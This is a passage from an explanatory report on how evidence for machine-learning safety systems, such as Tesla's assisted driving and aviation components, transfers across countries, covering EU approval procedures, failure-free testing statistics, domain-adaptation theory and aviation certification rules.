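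Tesla's system, until recently named Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches the road and remains responsible. Taking it to China was difficult partly because of the data. Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send video from its cars abroad, while the United States would not let it train the system in China. Tesla therefore used publicly available videos of Chinese streets and a simulator. Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest problems. Local rules close them to cars at certain hours, so more American video would not have solved the problem.

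Tesla's FSD system became available in China on a limited basis earlier in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). Tesla began sending the software to some more cars there on 4 December.

In Europe, Tesla relied on far more local evidence. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent over 18 months examining Tesla's FSD Supervised system before approving it on 10 April 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the evidence included 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system and more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself, on tracks and public roads. RDW compared the European test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system. RDW warns that the American and European software versions are not comparable, so a good American safety record would not have been direct evidence about the European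 product.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, noted a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. The Dutch transport minister replied that the approval was based on independently verified testing, not on those figures (Stockopedia, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). Outsiders can't fully check this, because RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish.

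After a parliamentary debate on 16 June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents". If incidents occur independently, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, at 95% confidence. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that in ordinary driving, so 24 million kilometres is too few to tell whether the system makes them more or less likely. Drivers may also have corrected mistakes before they became incidents, so the record reflects the car and its driver together. The kilometres were driven from April to June, on flat Dutch roads without snow or ice.

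### How one country's approval reaches the rest of the EU

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In the European Union (EU), an authority has to approve a type of vehicle or component before anyone can sell it, and an ordinary approval from one member state is valid in the others. Tesla's system did not fit the existing rules, partly because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods outside motorways. It therefore needed an exemption for new technology under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), and RDW describe the procedure:

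1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority and has to show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current rules require.
2. If the authority is satisfied, it grants a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country.
3. The authority asks the European Commission to authorise the approval for the whole EU.
4. Other member states may recognise the provisional approval while they wait, but don't have to.
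5. A committee of member states votes. Authorisation needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

If the vote succeeds, the approval becomes valid in every member state, including those that voted against it. If it fails, existing national approvals lapse too, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

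A successful vote also affects other manufacturers, because the Commission must then change the general rules to allow the technology. Traficom expects this change to take about two years. ETSC objects in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a committee is in effect making a major policy decision behind closed doors, with no formal opportunity for outsiders to comment.

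Lithuania, Estonia and Denmark recognised the Dutch approval early. Belgium followed in June, although *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* (Shahan, 2026) reported that Tesla still had to pass some tests there. In November, Italy became the first large country to recognise the approval, according to *L'Italie autorise le FSD de Tesla avant le vote européen* (Loupia, 2026). By early December, nearly a dozen countries besides the Netherlands had accepted it, and the committee was due to vote on 15 December.

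### The evidence other countries asked for

Finland did not simply accept the Dutch result. Traficom's overall view of the system was positive, and it had already allowed Tesla's own drivers to test it in Finland for several years. But in June it was still asking about conditions that are common there:

- On slippery roads, a car can suddenly lose stability at speed. Traficom wanted to know whether a driver could get both hands back on a moving steering wheel in time.
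- Finnish highways often have two-way traffic, speed limits of 60–100 km/h, and bends and hills that block the view. The system overtakes on such roads, although Tesla's manual says that it doesn't work optimally on sharp bends.
- Speeding is very common in Finland, and the system let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the detected limit.

EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026) reports that Nordic officials had also raised winter safety and speeding at the committee's meeting in May. More driving in the Netherlands would only slowly help answer some of these questions, since the country has few icy roads and almost no hills. The Finnish tests are a better source, but they used Tesla's own drivers, so they can't show how ordinary owners would react to a sudden skid.

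Data on Finnish traffic could show how fast other cars go, but it couldn't settle the dispute over how far above the speed limit an assisted car should be allowed to go. Tesla argued that drivers need some flexibility because the system may misread a limit, and because a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut the maximum margin above the limit from 50% to 10%, which lowers the highest setting on a road with an 80 km/h limit from 120 to 88 km/h. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW approved the changes.

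ETSC had asked governments to wait for safety evidence from Dutch roads before recognising the approval (Connected Automated Driving, *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*, 2026). Several countries went ahead anyway. The larger ones had more influence, because Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). France first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced its own tests in September, and on 4 December said it would vote in favour. It also asked Tesla for closer monitoring in France and a quick response to feedback from drivers there, so some of the local evidence will arrive only after the cars are in use.

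## What can be proved about a setting that has not been sampled

RDW's 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident could not rule out an incident rate of one per 8 million kilometres. The same calculation applies to any test without failures, and it shows that the most critical systems would need more testing than anyone can do. Computer scientists have also tried to prove how well a model will work in a new setting from which they have no labelled examples, but they have succeeded only by assuming something about that setting.

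### Three billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of no failures in n independent hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n hours without a failure the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r ≤ 3 / n

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the failure rates that different industries aim for. In aviation they range from about one per thousand hours for low-risk functions to one per billion hours for the most critical. Showing a rate of one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

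In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical methods cannot avoid the testing needed to confirm a very low failure rate. Their argument applies even when separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at such low rates would take about as much testing as confirming the low rate directly.

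Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how confident an assessor could reasonably become. An assessor who starts with no firm opinion and sees t hours without a failure should give the system only about a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so one year without a failure is little evidence that a system would last that long. After a test of feasible length, an assessor can be confident of such a low failure rate only if they were almost as confident beforehand.

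Littlewood, Strigini and others later replied to this problem with conservative Bayesian methods, which make the earlier confidence an explicit input. The assessor states only a belief that they can defend. For example, proofs and careful development might justify a 90% belief that the software has no faults at all. The method then makes the least favourable assumption about the other 10%, which here is a failure rate just above one per billion hours. After n hours without a failure, the probability of that rate is

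0.1 · e^(−n/10⁹) / (0.9 + 0.1 · e^(−n/10⁹))

This falls to 5% after about 750 million hours, which is a quarter of the original figure but still impractical. Most of the confidence comes from the 90% belief, so the assessor has to justify it. If the assessor could say only that the rate was probably no higher than one per billion, the least favourable assumption would put the rate right at that limit, and failure-free testing would add no confidence, however long it ran.

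Certification therefore doesn't rely on such tests. The aviation software standard DO-178C, as quoted by Lohn, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Some engineers want to estimate a failure probability for learned components anyway. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes testing a landing network mainly in the simulated conditions where it is likely to fail, then weighting each condition by how often it occurs. This needs far fewer tests than random sampling. But the applicant must first list all the conditions of use and their expected proportions, and an error in those proportions makes the estimated failure probability wrong too.

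All of these calculations assume that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Three billion failure-free hours over the United States would establish a very low failure rate there. An assessor would need an additional argument to draw any conclusion about Europe from those hours.

### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard form of that argument. For a model h, trained in an old setting and used in a new one,

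error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + d + λ

- **error_old(h)** is the error rate that an ordinary test at home estimates.
- **d** is a distance between the two settings. Take any two models of the same type, such as two networks with the same design, and measure how often they disagree with each other in each setting. The distance is the largest difference between the two settings for any such pair. It requires no labels, because it compares models with one another and not with the right answers.
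- **λ** shows whether one model could work in both settings. For every model of that type, add its error rate in the old setting to its error rate in the new one. λ is the smallest total.

To prove the bound, let f be the model with the smallest total. Wherever h is wrong in the new setting, either f is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's error there is at most f's error plus their rate of disagreement. Their rate of disagreement is at most d higher in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, h and f can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

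λ includes an error rate in the new setting, and calculating that takes right answers from the new setting. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, confirms that nobody can generally estimate λ without them. A developer can argue that λ must be small, for example because the geometry of a runway is the same everywhere. That is a claim about the world, and unlabelled recordings can't test it.

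The bound is also far too coarse for failure rates as low as aviation's. Even if two models never disagreed on a million independent recordings, their true rate of disagreement could still be three in a million.

### Identical images, different answers

Suppose a car has to predict from a single image whether another driver at a junction will give way. At home, drivers who flash their headlights give way and the others don't. The model learns this rule perfectly. The developer then considers two new countries, A and B, where flashing is more common. In B, a flash means the driver is coming through.

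| | Home | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who flash | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Flashing drivers give way | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model's error rate | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Distance d from home | – | 20% | 20% |
| λ | – | 0% | 10% |
| Bound on the error rate | – | 20% | 30% |

The images from A and B have exactly the same distribution, so the developer cannot learn which country is safe by analysing them. A different model wouldn't help either. Whatever answer a model gives for flashing drivers is wrong for 30% of drivers in one of the two countries, and even a model that guessed at random would be wrong at least 15% of the time in one of them.

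λ is 10% for country B because the best single rule for both places is "nobody gives way", which is wrong for the 10% of drivers who flash at home and for nobody in B. The bound then gives 30%, exactly the true error. A developer who assumed that λ was zero would have calculated 20%. A few seconds of video would settle the matter, because it would show what the other driver did next and so supply the label.

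*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the unlabelled inputs in the two settings are similar, that one model could do well in both settings, and that only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift). It proves that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success for any algorithm that has no labels from the new setting. Developers often state only covariate shift, which is not enough. Even if the right answer for every input is the same in both settings, a model can still be wrong on kinds of input that were missing from its training data.

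Some developers train a network to represent inputs from both settings in the same way, so that the distance between the settings almost disappears. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example of such a network that has a low error in the training setting but fails in the new one, because it represents inputs with different correct answers in the same way. In terms of the bound, the training reduces d but increases λ, and the developer can see only the change in d.

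The right assumptions may also not be enough in practice. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these samples can be unlabelled and come from the new setting, and unlabelled samples are usually much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

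### Reweighting the old results

If only the mix of inputs changes, a developer can correct the home results by weighting each test by Q(x)/P(x), as in the earlier example of a rare kind of input. This weight, called the density ratio or w, is how many times as common an input is in the new setting as at home. Suppose a developer has 10,000 test images of runways at home and knows how often each runway condition occurs in the new country.

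| Runway | Home tests | Mistakes | Share at home | Share abroad | Ratio w | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 9 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 5 |
| Wet | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 80 |
| Snow | 0 | – | 0% | 10% | undefined | ? |

The home error rate is 0.29%. After reweighting, mistakes on dry and wet runways contribute 0.85 percentage points to the error rate in the new setting. Snow could add between 0 and 10 percentage points, because there are no snow tests to reweight. In this case, the developer can at least detect the gap, because the weights average 0.9 instead of 1.

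Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. In this example, the 1,000 wet tests dominate the 9,000 dry ones, so all 10,000 together give only as much precision as about 4,300 equally weighted tests. The loss grows with the largest ratio, B. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), the number of labelled home samples needed to estimate an average to within ε grows at least in proportion to B/ε, even if both distributions are known exactly. If some condition is 1,000 times as common abroad as at home and the estimate has to be accurate to one in a million, that is of the order of a billion samples.

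Developers rarely know the two distributions exactly, because they can't count how often a particular image occurs. They usually estimate the ratios by training a second model to tell home images from foreign ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an image an 80% probability of being foreign, that image's ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the foreign images came from a different camera with a slight tint, the model might identify all of them. The ratios would then all be close to zero or very large, and the method would fail even if the tint made no difference to landing.

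*Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a procedure for systems that answer some cases themselves and pass the rest on. The procedure either certifies a limit on the error rate among the answered cases in the new setting or, when the evidence is too weak, refuses to certify one. The certificate assumes that there is no concept shift and that no ratio exceeds a known bound B, so it cannot cover snow in the example above.

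### Certificates for every setting within a distance

Another approach is to calculate the worst error rate the system could have in any setting within a chosen distance of the training data. This needs no data from the new country, but someone has to choose the distance and how to measure it.

The same example of a rare kind of input shows how much the choice matters. Its rise from 0.5% to 30% of cases raised the error rate from 0.2% to 6.1%. The table shows what three certificates would allow if the developer had chosen exactly the right distance and knew only the home error rate.

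| Measure of distance | Value here | Highest error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (the largest difference in how often any group of inputs occurs) | 29.5 percentage points | 30% |
| Largest density ratio | 60 | 12% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.98 | 25% |

All three certificates are valid but well above the true error rate, because each covers many settings that are worse than the actual one. For total variation, the worst case is the home error rate plus the distance, since the model could get all the additional cases wrong. For the largest ratio, the worst case is 60 times the home error rate.

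A divergence that looks small can still allow a large increase in the error rate. The DLR engineers rated a divergence of up to 0.05 as excellent when they compared collision-avoidance data with a target. If the full distribution of inputs differed by that much, an error rate of 0.1% on the data could rise to 2.3% in use. A developer who needs a low failure rate would have to show a much closer match.

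These figures also assume that the model's error on each input stays the same. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the 2010 bound that allows for concept shift by adding a term for how often the right answers differ. For country B in the headlight example, the total variation is 20% and the right answers differ for the 10% of home drivers who flash, so this version also gives 30%. The added term again depends on labels from the new setting.

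The main difficulty is choosing the distance. If it is too small, the new country may lie outside it, in which case the certificate doesn't apply. If it is large enough for every plausible country, the certificate may allow too many errors to be useful. With a density ratio or a divergence, a single new condition such as snow makes the distance infinite. Measuring the distance would solve this but requires samples from the new setting.

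The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* in 2025. The report lists as an open research question whether engineers can set limits in advance on how far conditions will shift. It also warns that a model trained to work across a wide range of distributions may be so conservative that it performs poorly. Proofs that a model withstands small changes to individual pixels don't solve the problem of shifting conditions, because changes such as weather often don't correspond to any simple alteration of an image.

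### Testing for a shift before accepting a model

The distance d in the 2010 bound can be estimated from unlabelled samples in principle, but the known methods take exponential time even for simple types of model. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found a way to avoid computing it. They allow the algorithm to refuse:

1. The algorithm receives labelled examples from home and unlabelled examples from the new setting.
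2. It runs a test that compares the two sets of inputs.
3. If they differ in a way that could matter, it rejects the new setting.
4. Otherwise it accepts and outputs a model.

The guarantee is that if the algorithm accepts, then with high probability the model's error rate in the new setting is at most ε, however different that setting is. The algorithm must also accept with high probability when the inputs in the two settings have the same distribution, so it can't meet the first condition by always rejecting.

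One such test calculates the average of each input, then of each product of two inputs, three inputs and so on up to some limit. It rejects the new setting if any of these averages differs too much from its value at home. Averages of products can reveal a mismatch that doesn't show up in the averages of single inputs. In the earlier example of two aircraft, the data had the right share of each condition but the wrong combinations. If "intruder above" and "own aircraft climbing" count as +1, and their opposites as −1, each input averages zero both in use and in the data. But the product of the two averages +0.6 in use and −0.6 in the data, so the test would reject the new setting.

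The test works for types of model that lie between two simple formulas (polynomials), one always above the right answer and one always below, with a small average gap between them in the training setting. The square of the gap is also a polynomial, and its average depends only on the averages that the test has compared. If those averages match, the gap is also small on average in the new setting, and the right answer still lies between the two polynomials.

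An error below ε is guaranteed only if one rule of the chosen type gives the right answer in both settings. If no rule does, the error can be as high as a multiple of λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm can remove the dependence on λ. Suppose 10% of drivers flashed their headlights in every country. The inputs would then match perfectly, and the algorithm would have to accept country B, where the model would be wrong 10% of the time. The weaker guarantee would still hold, because λ would also be 10%, but the developer could not learn the value of λ from the test.

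How long the calculation takes depends on the type of model and on the home data. In the table, d is the number of inputs, and the last column shows how the time grows.

| Type of model | Home data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule that splits the inputs through their centre | Smooth with a single peak (log-concave) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any linear rule | Bell curve in every direction | d to the power of about log(1/ε) |
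| Decision tree of size s | Independent yes-or-no inputs, each 50:50 | d to the power of about log(s/ε) |
| Neural network with one hidden layer and smooth (sigmoid) units | Bounded, without extreme concentrations | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Single unit that turns negative numbers into zero (ReLU) | The same | Exponential in 1/ε |
| Any convex region | Bell curve in every direction | At least exponential in d |

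*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) proves the results for neural units. It also covers deeper networks, but its upper bound on running time grows very quickly with depth and with the accuracy required. For a single ReLU unit, halving the permitted error roughly squares the bound. Networks like those in Daedalean's landing system contain a great many such units in many layers. The simple comparison of averages would also be impractical for the images they process, because an image with 49,152 numbers has about 1.2 billion products of two numbers and more than 10¹⁷ products of four.

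Real data rarely follow a bell curve in every direction, so it matters whether the conditions on the home data are necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that they are. Without any such condition, the problem is believed to be intractable even for linear rules. However, the researchers also found that an algorithm can learn linear rules efficiently from any home data if it can obtain the right answers at home for inputs it chooses. A developer with a simulator could do something similar by creating and labelling chosen cases.

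A developer often doesn't need to reject an entire country because of one unfamiliar condition. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends efficient methods for rejecting individual inputs to more types of model. These methods guarantee few errors on accepted inputs and few rejections in the home country, but they don't limit rejections in the new setting, so a landing aid could satisfy the guarantee while never giving guidance in Norway. The paper also covers an algorithm that must accept when the two settings are close, not only when they are identical. This is more useful to an exporter because the inputs in two countries will never match exactly.

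In November 2026, Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee for cases where no rule fits perfectly. Suppose the best available rule is wrong 2% of the time and there is no shift. The earlier definition let an algorithm accept with an error rate of about 6%, but the new one lowers the limit to about 4% because home error is no longer added separately. With a shift, the limit becomes the distance plus λ. The algorithm can aim for this limit without labels from the new setting, but λ remains unknown.

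### When unfamiliar inputs can be recognised

Developers who can't sample the new setting could still rely on the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs while it is in use, as Daedalean's image checks try to do. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and the system has to learn it from familiar inputs alone. Theorists have studied when this is possible.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every possible setting. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the same image can belong to either group, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Even without overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The researchers were more positive about narrower problems, such as a limited set of familiar distributions,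 or images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which extra assumptions help. One is that every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some known amount τ. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar one. At first it will also reject many familiar inputs, but it will reject fewer as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without such a gap, an unfamiliar input can lie arbitrarily close to a familiar one, and even unlimited data may not be enough.

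The number of examples needed can be enormous. If τ is about a tenth of each parameter's range, covering one parameter takes at least about ten examples, and covering six takes about a million. For an image made up of 49,152 numbers, the same reasoning gives a number of examples that is 49,153 digits long. Real images occupy only a tiny part of that space, so the true requirement must be much lower, but nobody knows by how much. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like these gaps. That could explain good benchmark results, but it gives a developer no reason to expect the same gap in another country.

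Detection also does not protect against concept shift. The headlights in country B look the same as those at home, so even a perfect detector would accept every image.

### Building the data around scenarios

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, thinks developers should stop relying on a single average. In a 2025 conference talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, he proposed starting as safety engineers already do, by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into scenarios, identifying the hazards in each and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Developers would then collect training data for every scenario, with more for the riskier ones, instead of gathering whatever they could find.

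The aim is to guarantee accuracy for any mix of scenarios. The overall error rate is the average of the error rates in each scenario, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A developer who showed that the error rate was below 0.1% in every scenario would not need to know how common fog is in the customer's country.

The proof is valid only for scenarios on the list, and only if each scenario's error rate stays the same abroad. It also needs more testing. Showing that the error rate in one scenario is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent tests without a mistake, so 200 scenarios would take about 600,000.

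Dietterich also wants developers to check what the model does between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, the check looks for the largest value of

| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

as α goes from 0 to 1. This is the difference between the model's output and a straight line between the two examples. If the model outputs 0.2 at one altitude and 0.6 at a slightly higher one, a straight line gives 0.4 halfway between them. An output of 0.9 there would be a warning, and the developer would collect more data. Dietterich concedes that the available methods may not scale to large networks. The check seems better suited to quantities such as altitude and speed than to images, since the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure that no camera would record in flight. It also can't reveal anything about snow if no example contains snow.

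Dietterich relies on monitoring to catch hazards that nobody listed. Operators would treat anomalies and near misses as early warnings, including near misses that the system doesn't register. For example, a car may report no problem because it stayed the required two metres from a pedestrian, even though it would have come too close if the pedestrian hadn't jumped out of the way. Developers would be ready to resume the design process when such a warning appeared. This gives them a chance to find a new hazard before it causes harm, but only once the system is in use.

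The National Academies report recommends a similar method. It adds that a separate team should write its own data requirements for verification, because agreement between independent teams suggests that neither has missed much. Each learned component would have a detector for novel inputs. Developers would collect data on those inputs, retrain the component and verify it again.

A novelty detector may miss an unfamiliar setting because the network learns only the features that its training task requires. If every runway in the training images was dry, the network may have no feature that separates wet from dry, and the detector would then treat a flooded runway as familiar. Engineers can test the detector on known novelties, but the result applies to future ones only if the known ones are representative. The National Academies found that this assumption "cannot be checked prior to deployment",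 and concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because these components give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

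## Which evidence authorities accept from abroad

Without samples from a country or assumptions about it, nobody can prove how a learned component will perform there, so the country's authorities have to decide how far to trust evidence from elsewhere. EU law now has an explicit requirement about the geographical setting of data, but it doesn't apply directly to aircraft, road vehicles or weapons.

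### What the EU's AI Act requires of data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems' training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect whatever is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. Developers must examine where the data came from, what they assume the data represent, and which gaps would prevent them from complying.

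The Act sets no thresholds. Both requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, which the developer defines, much as an aircraft manufacturer declares an operational design domain (ODD). A developer can therefore narrow the purpose to fit the data. A developer can also take a setting into account without collecting data there. For example, a company that trained an X-ray reader on American patients could argue that lungs and scanners are the same in Europe, and an authority would have to judge whether that was true.

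*Article 42*, also published by the European Commission, gives developers with local data an easier route. If they have trained and tested a system on data reflecting its intended setting, authorities presume that the data meet the requirement about setting, but not the other requirements. For example, a random sample of patients from the hospitals that will use the X-ray reader could include nobody with a certain rare disease. The developer would benefit from the presumption but could still fail the requirement on completeness.

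The presumption saves less work than it seems to, because the developer must first show that the data reflect the setting, which is nearly the same as meeting the requirement. A developer without local data may still comply, but must show this in another way.

### Which products the duties cover

A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. The listed uses include recruitment, exam scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft also counts as high-risk if EU law requires an independent assessment of the product. Article 10 applies directly to both groups.

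Aircraft and road vehicles have their own approval laws, so Articles 10 and 42 of the AI Act don't apply to them directly. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The Act excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one reason is that public international law governs military activity.

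The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It left the wording on representative data and geographical setting alone but changed when and where it applies:

- For the listed uses, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- For safety components of products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
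- Machinery no longer falls under Article 10 directly. The Commission has to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- The Commission can limit the data duties for products whose own laws already give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.
- The duty to take the Act into account now covers more parts of aviation law.
- Member states may let developers test AI in aircraft, vehicles and machinery under real conditions, if they first adopt a framework for such tests.

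The last of these changes could make local evidence easier to collect, but another part of the law lets companies avoid providing it. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the duties start, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting them. A medical device first sold in Portugal in July 2028 could be sold in Finland in 2029 with no Finnish data if its design hadn't changed. However, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

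### How aviation authorities accept each other's certificates

An aircraft manufacturer obtains a certificate from its home authority. A foreign authority then validates that certificate instead of repeating the whole examination. The agreement between the United States and the EU allows three levels of scrutiny. For some approvals, the foreign authority accepts the home authority's decision outright. For others, it issues its own approval without a technical review. For the rest, it reviews selected items, such as new technology or differences between the two sets of rules.

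A learned component would probably count as new technology, so the second authority could ask about its training data. But the procedure is meant to avoid repeating work, and it has no standard step for comparing the data with the second country's traffic, weather or airports. EUROCONTROL's test of ACAS Xa on European traffic was a separate project that took years.

The first authority is more likely to look at the data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how Collins Aerospace sought FAA approval for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the FAA the following:

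- the network's design and ODD
- a description of the training data, including how the company had collected and curated them
- the training procedure
- test results

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", the FAA's usual tool for novel designs.

This shows that an authority can examine training data within the existing process. It is weaker evidence about moving a system abroad. The network replaces a slower algorithm, so its task is closer to copying a collision-avoidance table than to recognising foreign runways. Collins also chose the function because mistakes would do little harm. The function has software level D, on a scale from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

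### Where the FAA and EASA differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards-first" and the FAA's as "applications-first". EASA has written general objectives for data and learning, including those that the DLR engineers tried to apply. The FAA prefers to settle each case within existing rules and generalise later. It starts with low-risk functions and with models that stop learning before they enter service.

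The FAA has told manufacturers that it expects them to demonstrate certain properties of a trained model, including precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and data completeness, meaning that the data cover the valid range of every input. Representativeness isn't listed separately, but it still matters because expected error is an average over inputs and so depends on how often each kind of input occurs. A manufacturer could have data covering every altitude and still report an expected error based on American traffic, which might not hold elsewhere.

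A June 2026 report on a US research project, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommended new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The project ended in September 2024.

Authorities usually accept each other's findings because they have already agreed on a standard. For ordinary aircraft software, both the FAA and EASA accept DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. The planned equivalent for machine learning is ED-324/ARP6983, from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International. The two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments and that the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

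The standard's first edition will cover only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to software level C, which corresponds to "major" failures. Balduzzi and colleagues rated wrong landing guidance as major when a pilot can see the runway. They rated the same failure as catastrophic in an autonomous landing system, so the standard would not cover such a system.

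Publishing the standard may not settle the disagreement either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model performs. Even if both authorities adopt the standard, it will only give them a common way to check data against a declared ODD. They would still have to find out whether the ODD describes both countries.

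### European rules still in preparation

EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

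A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not yet appeared when Ryan wrote. Until these rules take effect, EASA can handle individual applications through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules don't cover.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has posted EASA's special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), on its consultation site with a British cover page. The condition requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's guidance (2021). EASA has since published a second issue and proposed a third. A manufacturer could probably show both authorities much of the same evidence, but the condition contains nothing about British airports or weather. Copying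 the condition also doesn't mean accepting EASA's certificates, since each authority still decides whether the applicant has met it.

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA wrote that it did not mean to suggest "that one regulatory model should be copied unchanged". It noted that operations and digital maturity vary across the region, and offered questions for authorities to ask instead. They include how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, where the system's intended domain ends, and how the operator will detect drift in the data after approval. EASA also suggested that authorities ask about data sources before discussing a detailed route to approval.

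These are good questions for an importing authority, but when it asks whether the data are representative, it should also ask which place they represent. An applicant could truthfully answer that its data represent the declared domain. The authority would then have to check whether that domain includes, for example, its own country's monsoon season and mountain airports.

### Weapons and data the buyer cannot see

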